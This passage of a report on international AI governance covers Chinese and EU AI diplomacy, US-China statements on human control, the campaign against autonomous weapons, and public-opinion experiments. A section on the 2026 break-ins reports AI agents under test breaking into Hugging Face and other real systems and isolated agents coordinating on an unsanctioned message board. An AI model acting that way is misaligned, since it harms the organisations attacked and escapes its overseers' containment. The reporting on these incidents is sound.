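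Those signatures make part of Basu's argument out of date. In May he wrote that developing countries had not backed China's new institution, though many used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars. Two months later a good number had backed it. But Tanner and colleagues report that experts at their July forum saw the signing as mostly for show, with no clear commitments and no Western and few African countries taking part. The forum belongs to two Western think tanks, so its participants were perhaps inclined to be unimpressed, but the shortage of African signatures is a problem for an organisation meant to speak for poorer countries. Participants also suggested that China had done more to build other countries' AI abilities by giving away models than through diplomacy.

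Basu sees China's AI diplomacy as a state-centred project. *China's AI Diplomacy* (Song, Su and Tran, 2025), which draws on interviews, case studies and document analysis, found a shift towards a mixed model with many kinds of participants. Both can be right, because Basu also notes the growing role of companies, academics and "government-organized" NGOs. More kinds of participants are now involved, but the government still decides what China proposes.

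China's message appeals to governments because it matches what they already wanted. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the first UN Global Dialogue. Governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

### Europe's market as a megaphone

The EU also promotes its rules through speeches. At the Global Dialogue its representative, Roberto Viola, called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. But the EU's influence comes mainly from the "Brussels effect", a term the law professor Anu Bradford coined in 2012. Companies that want European customers must follow European rules, and many apply those rules everywhere because running two systems costs more. Their home governments may then copy the rules, partly because domestic firms already comply. Rogers's complaint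 about foreign speech laws and Brussels's pride in its regulation both concern this mechanism.

The EU's AI rules spread unevenly beyond Europe. A company can withhold a product from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with models that handled images as well as text. The effects of tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to confine to Europe, because a developer normally trains one model for the whole world, so a fix made for European regulators reaches everyone. Legislators elsewhere also imitate EU rules. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" systems, much like the EU's "high-risk" category. But Korean legislators also had their own reasons to regulate, and gave as much attention to promoting the industry as to regulating it.

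The EU has since weakened its own example. This summer it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, though rules on transparency took effect on 2 August. American officials had pressed for less regulation, but large European companies had also asked for a two-year pause in 2025, so the delay is poor evidence that American public diplomacy worked. In June the European Commission also presented a package on technological independence. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said it was meant to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The EU joined Pax Silica the same month.

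### Buying from both sides: the Gulf and India

The clearest evidence that countries can use another country's technology without adopting its rules comes from the Gulf. *Polycentric Power Plays* (Tran and Gulrez, 2026) uses official documents and case studies to compare China's AI diplomacy in all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council. Some of these states depend heavily on Chinese infrastructure but have adopted few Chinese ideas about governance. Others limit Chinese companies to certain projects and bring their regulations closer to Western ones. Exporting American chips may likewise fail to spread American rules.

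Gulf governments use the rivalry to get better terms. In 2024 the Emirati firm G42 agreed to give up Chinese hardware, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it. G42 changed which hardware it bought, and did so in return for money, so this was economic pressure more than persuasion. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates both joined Pax Silica in early 2026, and by November Qatar had its deal on chip exports.

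India has less money but a market of 1.4 billion people. Its government rents out American-designed chips at subsidised prices so that Indian firms can train their own models. It has also collected training data in many Indian languages, an effort that speakers at the Hoover meeting praised. India joined Pax Silica during its own AI summit, but it still requires payment companies to store payment records in India, the kind of rule that Rubio's diplomats have orders to oppose.

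Few countries can bargain like this. The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, and India has a large market. A small, poor country may get only one serious offer, in which case the supplier's terms matter much more.

### What Washington and Beijing have both said about human control

American and Chinese officials have publicly agreed on one point about AI, that humans should stay in control of it. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Later meetings between the presidents went further, but the record of what they agreed has become weaker since the first of those meetings.

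| Meeting | What a government put in writing | What officials only said |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Both governments' summaries: humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | An American announcement of a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | China's account: AI should be "always under human control" | Trump: some "joint guardrails" are needed. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary: humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI |

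The Lima sentence is the strongest of these because it appeared in both governments' summaries and is specific enough that a violation would be clear. It required no change from the United States, since the Pentagon had already promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" on nuclear decisions. China's commitment was new, but no evidence suggests that China had planned to let a machine launch its missiles, so both countries promised to continue their existing practice.

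After the Shenzhen talks, the two governments did not publish matching statements. Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) notes that Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. If the agreement exists, it would go well beyond the one reached in Lima, because militaries use AI to pick targets far more often than anyone considers a nuclear launch. As things stand, neither government could hold the other to it.

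China's phrase was not new either, since the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative already stated that AI should always remain under human control. Chinese documents pair it with demands for state authority over technology, so Beijing may mean control by governments. Bessent was talking about soldiers and commanders. Others use the phrase to express the fear that no one will be able to control AI. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Almost no government would object to human control in any of these senses, so agreement is easy and is little evidence of how governments will act.

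A vague phrase can still be the beginning of a norm. The idea has lasted through a change of American president, even though the new administration dropped most of its predecessor's language on AI safety. The United States and China are the two states whose absence would most weaken a norm on military AI, and Finnemore and Sikkink gave such states special weight. There is therefore a small norm on the decision to use nuclear weapons, to which both countries have publicly committed, and no sign that either has broken it.

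For other military uses of AI, there is so far only a phrase. The closest thing to a test is the American rules on autonomous weapons, which are changing. In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on these weapons within 90 days, and to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The new directive matters more than the Shenzhen remarks because officers have to follow it. If a Chinese diplomat quoted Bessent's words to criticize the directive, or an American official felt obliged to explain how the directive fits those words, that would be better evidence of a norm than another summit at which both presidents endorse human control.

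## How do campaign groups and the press win support for AI rules?

Campaign groups have found it easier to get AI onto governments' agendas than to persuade governments to adopt rules. The longest-running campaign, against autonomous weapons, began in 2012. About 130 countries now support a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, but in November 2026 governments agreed only to spend two more years drafting a text. Campaigns about the most advanced AI have gathered signatures much faster but have won even less. The quickest official reactions of 2026 came after companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

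### Seven groups and a name

Until 2012 autonomous weapons interested only a small community of specialists. In October that year seven organisations, including Human Rights Watch, met in New York and formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. A month later Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. A contributor to the political science blog Duck of Minerva thought the report had defined the "killer robot" issue much more clearly, because people had previously confused these weapons with drones and offered a jumble of arguments against them.

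The Stop Killer Robots coalition launched in London in April 2013. Its *Campaign launch in London* describes a conference for about 65 campaigners from 30 organisations, a news conference and a "friendly" robot in Parliament Square. The coalition wanted governments to ban killer robots before anyone had built them.

Diplomats responded quickly to calls for a ban on autonomous weapons. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, presented a report on the weapons to the Human Rights Council, and 20 states spoke on the subject for the first time. Only Britain publicly opposed a ban. In November the 117 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts. In *Our first year of campaigning*, the Stop Killer Robots coalition claims much of the credit for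 drawing attention to the issue.

Rosert and Sauer (2020) found in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that governments agreed almost unanimously that campaigners were the reason the UN had taken up autonomous weapons. Campaigns often claim this kind of influence, but here the claim has good support because the evidence comes from the governments whose agenda changed. Most effects of the internet-freedom conferences are less well supported.

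Rosert and Sauer were less impressed by the campaign's strategy, which they compared with successful efforts against landmines and blinding lasers. The name "killer robots" attracted journalists, who routinely illustrated their stories with the Terminator, but it also made the subject sound like science fiction, so opponents could call the talks premature. Efforts to ban lasers had faced the same problem in the 1970s, when diplomats treated them as one of several "future weapons". Diplomats banned blinding lasers in 1995, after supporters of a ban had focused on blindness, an injury that is easy to imagine.

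Weapon autonomy is not associated with a characteristic injury or a famous photograph. It is also a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and an autonomous drone may look exactly like one that a person is steering. Rosert and Sauer added that the main legal argument of the campaign against autonomous weapons, that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, might weaken as the technology improved. They advised campaigners to argue from human dignity, and to demand human control over all weapons instead of a ban on one category.

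Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that now has more than 300 member organisations, wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, so that people keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

### "Slaughterbots"

In 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning of a "military AI arms race", as Sauer (2016) recounts in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*. Two years later Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, turned to film. He told Crowder (2017) that he had written a one-page outline for a short film, but that little of it survived in the final script. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, paid for the film.

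According to Common Dreams (2017), Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute showed the film "Slaughterbots" at a campaign event in Geneva while government experts were meeting there. *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), from Russell's research centre, CHAI, describes the film as being about swarms of tiny armed drones used in assassinations and terrorist attacks.

The Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) reports more than 70 million views for the first *Slaughterbots* film, a figure from the film's own sponsor. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, acknowledges that some critics called the plot unrealistic. The institute released the sequel shortly before the CCW's review conference of December 2021, which failed to agree on steps towards new law. Stop Killer Robots then accused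 the United States, Russia and a few others of using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage. The films clearly won attention, but nobody has traced a change in a government's position to them.

### Voting in New York, consensus in Geneva

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed attempt and helped to make treaties elsewhere. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* lists the pandemic as one of three reasons why the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed longer. In 2020, Rosert and Sauer gave another reason, which was that only 30 CCW members wanted immediate negotiations on a binding text and no influential state was leading them.

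Supporters therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, which, as the Arms Control Association points out, decides by majority.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the UN secretary-general |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
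| Disarmament committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the CCW's draft, "with a view to future negotiation" |

The Assembly totals come from the UN General Assembly's official records, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and its 2024 successor of the same name. Stop Killer Robots gives the committee's total in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and reports the latest vote, held this autumn, in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

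The UN resolutions on autonomous weapons could win large majorities because they required little of states. The United States voted for the 2023 text, according to Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that the 2024 resolution did not mandate treaty negotiations because a few states, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed such a mandate.

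States that expect to fight, or that build autonomous weapons, were the least willing to commit themselves. Russia and Belarus voted against both Assembly resolutions. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* names China, India, Israel and Ukraine among the countries that abstained in 2024. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also abstained, and the following year they gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty.

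Support for a treaty grew all the same. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules by August, about two-thirds of the UN's members and twice the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected a norm to reach its tipping point. The campaign counted more than 70 that were ready to negotiate from the draft CCW experts had been writing. But several of the states that the norm needs most still did not support it, and under the consensus rule that was enough to prevent a treaty.

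### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The CCW instead told its experts to work until 2026 on the elements of a possible text. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) criticised this decision as the lowest common denominator. In early September 2026 the experts adopted their report by consensus. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreed definition of the weapons a first step towards talks on a treaty.

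The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but agency reports support the outline of his account.

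Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the main phrases were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. On Friday a new draft offered a "framework protocol", though few people seemed to know what that was. Overnight the majority gave ground several times:

- The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
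- At about two in the morning, supporters offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions had gone.

Governments agreed to work out an instrument by consensus within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries had backed adopting binding rules quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

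Governments have still not settled whether the instrument will be binding or prohibit anything. The experts' draft did not cover weapons that target people, which the campaign considers the most important case. Supporters may also give up on the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of members, at least 65, can call a conference to negotiate a protocol. The campaign counted 66 willing to negotiate from the experts' draft, but governments willing to negotiate alongside Russia may not vote to bypass it.

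The campaign has therefore won attention and partly framed the debate, since even reluctant governments now discuss human control, but it has not changed what armies do. Campaigners report autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine, and *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes a few uses in conflict zones but no widespread rollout. The US Defense Department issued its first policy on such weapons in 2012, two days after the Human Rights Watch report, which was too soon for the policy to be a response.

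### Three statements about advanced AI

Some of the people behind "Slaughterbots" have since campaigned for limits on AI in general. Russell's centre at Berkeley helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and the Future of Life Institute, which paid for the film, organised the Statement on Superintelligence. A third statement came from inside the industry.

| Statement | Demand | Signatories | Official response by early December 2026 |
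|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement, with enforcement, on what AI must never do, by the end of 2026 | More than 200 public figures and 70 organisations at launch | No agreement. An American official told the UN Security Council the same week that Washington rejected global governance of AI |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 800 people at launch, and over 100,000 later | No ban. Two members of Congress introduced a bill for one in September 2026 |
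| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | American support for an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on AI in September, which covers related ground |

The Statement on Superintelligence had an unusually wide range of signatories, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. This shows that the worry crosses party lines, but it gives a government little reason to act, because few of the signatories can offer or withhold anything it wants. The Future of Life Institute had the same problem when it asked AI companies in March 2023 to pause their largest training runs for six months. More than 30,000 people signed the request, but no leading company paused.

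The employees' letter has fewer names but is probably the strongest evidence of the three, because its signatories asked a government to help slow work that they know well and are paid to do. Within two months Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would provide for outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The letter's influence on the executives is hard to judge because the industry was also dealing with the break-ins.

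### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real systems during tests. Meta and Google confirmed cases of their own. Australia's government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, and the prime minister called this "completely unacceptable".

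Officials moved much faster than they ever had on autonomous weapons. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies, perhaps within the month. Both companies also let outside evaluators work inside them, Anthropic from October and OpenAI from November, though no law required it.

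Nearly all of these steps relied on powers that governments already had. The Commission used its new powers under the EU's AI Act, which resulted from years of lobbying and negotiation. Some lawyers doubt that even this law covers the break-ins, because it exempts research. Officials seem to have acted when they did because of the incidents, but earlier legislation determined what they could do. Campaigners who help to pass a dull reporting law may therefore influence the response to a later crisis more than those who campaign during it.

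Events have not had the same effect on autonomous weapons. The wars in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East raised alarm, as Reuters noted in November, but they also showed armies how useful the weapons could be. The difference is probably that governments were supervisors or victims in the break-ins, so they had a reason to act. They use autonomous weapons themselves, and defence ministries have a reason to resist limits on weapons that work.

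### What the press reported

Reporters in Geneva described the same decision very differently. The Associated Press emphasised that governments had made "no firm commitment", while Reuters wrote of new rules "within two years". Agence France-Presse was the most hopeful, as the New Indian Express headline *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) suggests. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the UN had put off the rules until 2028. All four versions are defensible because the decision set a two-year deadline but imposed no obligation. A reader who saw only one headline could reasonably have believed either that a treaty was coming or that the talks had failed.

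All four headlines used the term "killer robots", usually in quotation marks, as did Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) the day before. Thirteen years after the campaign's launch, journalists use its term even when they report its defeats.

Coverage of the break-ins mostly followed what the companies disclosed, and headlines tended to blame the software. Fortune wrote of "rogue AI incidents", and The Indian Express reported that Gemini had "hacked three companies". Anthropic judged its own models' behaviour misaligned, but it also reported that someone had misconfigured the tests and left them connected to the internet. Readers who hear only about rogue software are likely to ask whether AI is safe. If they hear about the misconfigured tests, they may also ask who was responsible for them, which is the question California's lawsuit depends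 on.

Earlier research also found that press coverage of AI depended on companies. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, studied 760 articles from six British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and about a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, found that articles mentioned benefits more often than risks but described the risks in more detail.

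The tone of press coverage seems to have darkened after the release of ChatGPT. In *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT*, Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins (2023) examined British headlines from the first months of 2023 and found that many warned of impending danger. These studies cover only British and American outlets and predate the break-ins, so they offer little evidence about the press in most of the countries that vote at the UN. But they suggest that campaigners compete for attention with companies that supply most of the news.

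### Who gets to take part?

Critics complain that experts in rich countries run these campaigns and leave out everyone else. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, surveyed organisations for its *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* and found that only 17 per cent tried to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated. About a third wanted to but did not. Respondents blamed a lack of money and technical staff, and groups in poorer countries also cited travel costs, strict visa rules and the dominance of English.

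Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that there is plenty of money for people who want "red lines and guardrails", but that funders "cut you out" if you ask whether the police or welfare offices need AI at all. If she is right, campaigns such as the Global Call for AI Red Lines are easy to fund partly because they don't question the spread of AI.

Governments of poorer countries have been among the main supporters of the campaign on autonomous weapons, which answers part of this complaint. In 2020, most of the 30 governments that wanted immediate negotiations were from the Global South, and Austria was the only EU member among them. Co-sponsors of the 2025 resolution included Sierra Leone, Kiribati and Sri Lanka. But a government's vote does not show that its citizens' groups had a say, and the groups that founded the coalition were mostly Western. CIVICUS found that local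 groups in Brazil successfully opposed a weak AI bill that the industry favoured, which suggests that they have more influence over legislation at home than over declarations abroad.

### Does alarm serve the companies?

The companies that warn about AI also sell it, and a warning that a product could overwhelm humanity is a sort of advertisement for its power. When the 2023 pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics of the industry said it fed hype about imaginary systems and distracted people from present harms such as worker exploitation. Sacks instead suspects that large companies want rules that only they can afford to follow.

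Some evidence supports Sacks's suspicion. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

Alarm about AI has also begun to create legal risk for the companies. On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they cited warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Self-interest also does not explain the employees' letter well, since staff gain little from rules that slow their employers. A selfish motive does not make a warning false either, and the break-ins happened whatever the companies hoped to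 gain by disclosing them.

### Do large coalitions settle for vague texts?

Critics also say that large coalitions win signatures by keeping their texts vague. Anzabi (2026), in *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*, faults the New Delhi Declaration for having no way to hold anyone to account. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines gave examples of possible limits but left governments to choose them, which made the call easier to sign and harder to refuse outright.

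The Geneva text on autonomous weapons became vague because the roughly 100 countries that supported binding rules kept trying to satisfy a few opponents, not because the coalition was large. A smaller group could have written a clear treaty without those opponents, but it would not have bound Russia or the United States. Campaigners have accepted vague texts before and gained from them. The 2013 mandate promised only four days of discussion, and the campaign admitted that it looked "underwhelming and unambitious", but every later negotiation on these weapons in Geneva grew out of it.

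Løvold thinks states that want to protect people from AI weapons will now have to do so outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots had already told governments in August that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum. Their supporters would have to decide whether a strong treaty without the main military powers is worth more than a weak one with them, but the two-year mandate lets them postpone that decision until 2028.

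## Does persuasion change opinion and policy?

Campaigners, broadcasters and diplomats assume that they can change minds abroad and that changed minds will move governments. Experiments support the first assumption better than the second. A foreign government can usually shift opinion by a few percentage points, and sometimes by much more, but researchers have rarely followed the effect for longer than a few weeks. Most people already favour regulating AI but don't care enough about it to make a government act, and messages aimed directly at officials may do more than messages aimed at the public.

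### What a leader's visit does

Leaders choose which countries to visit, so comparing the countries they visit with those they skip would be misleading. Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Kelly Matush avoided this problem in 2021 by using Gallup polls, which cover more than 160 countries and are sometimes under way when a foreign leader arrives. (Benjamin Goldsmith is a political scientist, not to be confused with Jack Goldsmith, the law professor who wrote about the failure of internet freedom.) They found 86 such visits, by 15 leaders from nine countries to 38 others, and compared people interviewed in the five days before each visit began with people interviewed in the five days after, 32,456 people in all.

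Approval of the visiting leader rose by 2.3 percentage points and disapproval fell by 1.4. The gain in approval is about two-fifths of the normal yearly change in a foreign leader's approval, and it lasted about 20 days. In the 17 cases where the researchers could not confirm that local media had covered any public event, the visit had no effect. Leaving out visits that came with aid, threats or business deals made little difference, so press coverage of the leader's public appearances probably explains most of the gain.

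This is good evidence that public diplomacy can work, but Gallup asked about the leader's job performance, not about a policy. A Dane who thought more highly of Barack Obama after his 2009 trip to Copenhagen may not have changed her mind about anything he wanted Denmark to do.

The audience also has to trust the visitor. In *Spinning the Globe?*, an earlier study of American visits after the attacks of September 2001, Goldsmith and Horiuchi emphasised the credibility of American leaders abroad. Rhee, Crabtree and Horiuchi (2021), in *Perceived Motives of Public Diplomacy Influence Foreign Public Opinion*, argue that the benefit of public diplomacy shrinks, and may vanish, once foreign citizens suspect the motives behind it. Nye's advice about credibility therefore has some experimental support.

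### Videos from Beijing and Washington

The largest effect in this literature comes from an experiment by Daniel Mattingly and five co-authors, who tested real government videos on 6,276 people in 19 countries. According to SCCEI's *Can China Sell the “China Model” to a Global Audience?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, one group watched two Chinese government videos, one watched two American ones, one watched one of each, and a control group watched two nature films.

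In the control group, 16 per cent preferred China's political model to America's, compared with 54 per cent of those who had watched the Chinese videos. The American videos raised support for the American system by only 8 points. When people saw one video from each government, support for China's system rose by 6 points.

There are reasons to be cautious about the jump from 16 to 54 per cent. The abstract of *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025) describes the average respondent as moving from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one, which suggests that many people held their first preference loosely. They also knew little about China. Mazzocco (2023), in *Chinese State Media Abroad*, notes that 43 per cent of the control group believed China had a democratic political system. The American videos had less room to increase support, since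 84 per cent of the control group already preferred the American system. Participants answered the questions soon after watching, so the experiment cannot show whether the change lasted even a week. Mazzocco thought the long-term effect needed more research.

Two of the same researchers then tested Chinese messages on Americans in a more natural setting. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited more than 8,500 people to use it for four minutes. Some feeds included clips from Chinese state media, others included videos by influencers who praise China, and others had neither. Most participants could skip videos. Each extra minute of influencer videos improved opinions of China by about 0.1 on a four-point scale, while each extra minute of state media lowered them by 0.05.

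Similar state media won people over in 19 countries but put Americans off. Content explains part of the difference. The most damaging clips criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power, including foreign ministry officials attacking American policies, while the most persuasive influencers showed modern cities and electric cars. Incerti and colleagues could not separate the effect of the content from the effect of who delivered it. Neither kind of video changed how many people signed a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen killings. Nobody knows how long the shift in attitudes lasts.

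Only one of these experiments comes close to the conditions of a real campaign. In *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, Kao (2026) paid Taiwanese voters to read political news from *The China Times*, a newspaper group with close ties to Beijing, during the two weeks before the January 2020 election. A comparison group read the outlet's entertainment news. Among participants who had not intended to vote for Han Kuo-yu, Beijing's favoured candidate, 15.9 per cent shifted towards him. Most of those who shifted either had no party loyalty or viewed China favourably. The reading tended to backfire among those who already distrusted Beijing. Han lost the election by 57 per cent to 39.

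Foreign messages therefore seem to work best on people whose opinions are weak. That might make AI rules a promising subject, since few people have firm views on topics such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But later messages can easily change those weak opinions too.

### What messages about AI do

In an early AI experiment, now mostly of historical interest, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) tested whether science fiction affects views of autonomous weapons. They found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. Reminding these heavy viewers of popular culture before asking the question strengthened the link. The correlation doesn't show that the films caused the opposition, since anxious people may choose frightening films, but it offers some support to campaigners who thought the name "killer robots" was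 useful despite the ridicule.

The best-tested question about AI messages is whether talk of human extinction distracts people from current harms, as critics of the 2023 pause letter claimed. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

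Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which every group thought much more likely than catastrophe. The best evidence that such headlines distract from present harms came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The drop did not appear in the third experiment, which repeated the measure with 4,800 people.

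That is a fairly strong answer about individuals reading headlines, but it doesn't settle the critics' main worry. A ministry with one budget and a small staff has to choose between two dangers that a survey respondent can simply rate as serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the effect on agendas, funding and regulators' attention as unsettled.

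Present harms also seem better at getting people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 message test with 1,063 respondents, risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and extinction came last in every demographic group. A campaign that wants ordinary voters to write to their representatives should probably talk about schools and work, even if its organisers are more worried about losing control of AI.

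A live audience may be easier to persuade, though the evidence is weak. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of 89 people at a Harvard event about AI. Their average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The poll had no control group, the respondents had chosen to attend, and most already thought the risk was 40 per cent or higher.

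### Does it matter which country is asking?

Evidence on foreign endorsement of AI rules is mostly indirect. For *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, the political scientist Xiaojun Li ran parallel surveys in the United States and China. People in both countries trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. On that evidence, a Chinese endorsement would make it harder to win Americans' support for an AI treaty.

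In research on climate treaties, news that the other country would not sign a treaty lowered support for signing it among American and Chinese students and adults. News that China would sign raised support among American adults but had no noticeable effect on American students. People may distrust a rival's advice and still want the rival bound by the same rules. If the same holds for AI, Beijing would raise American support for a treaty more by accepting its limits than by recommending it.

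In a Pew Research Center poll of 25 countries, people tended to trust their own country most to regulate AI, and trusted the EU more than the United States or China (Combs 2025, *AI anxiety*). About half trusted the EU, according to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*. Some of the EU's lead comes from its own citizens, since large majorities in Germany and the Netherlands had confidence in it. The poll still suggests that the EU starts with more goodwill than the United States or China, and that a foreign government persuades best when the local government repeats its message.

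### Most people already want rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report the most detailed cross-national survey of preferences about AI rules in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries, highest in China, Britain and the United States and lowest in South Africa and India.

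They then ran a conjoint experiment, asking people to choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could work out how much weight people gave to each. Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 points, roughly 56 per cent to 44. The preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong. In China the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance, and respondents preferred national rules. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

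American polls with different wording give more internationalist results. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that respondents considered American dominance in AI very important but still preferred to have multinational bodies and public-private partnerships run its oversight. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Answers about international bodies evidently depend a good deal on the alternatives pollsters offer, while answers about safety vary less.

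Governments often ignore these majorities. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found in July 2025 that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning weapons that fire autonomously. Sixteen months later, American diplomats in Geneva opposed the quick adoption of binding rules on such weapons, and there is no sign that this hurt the administration at home.

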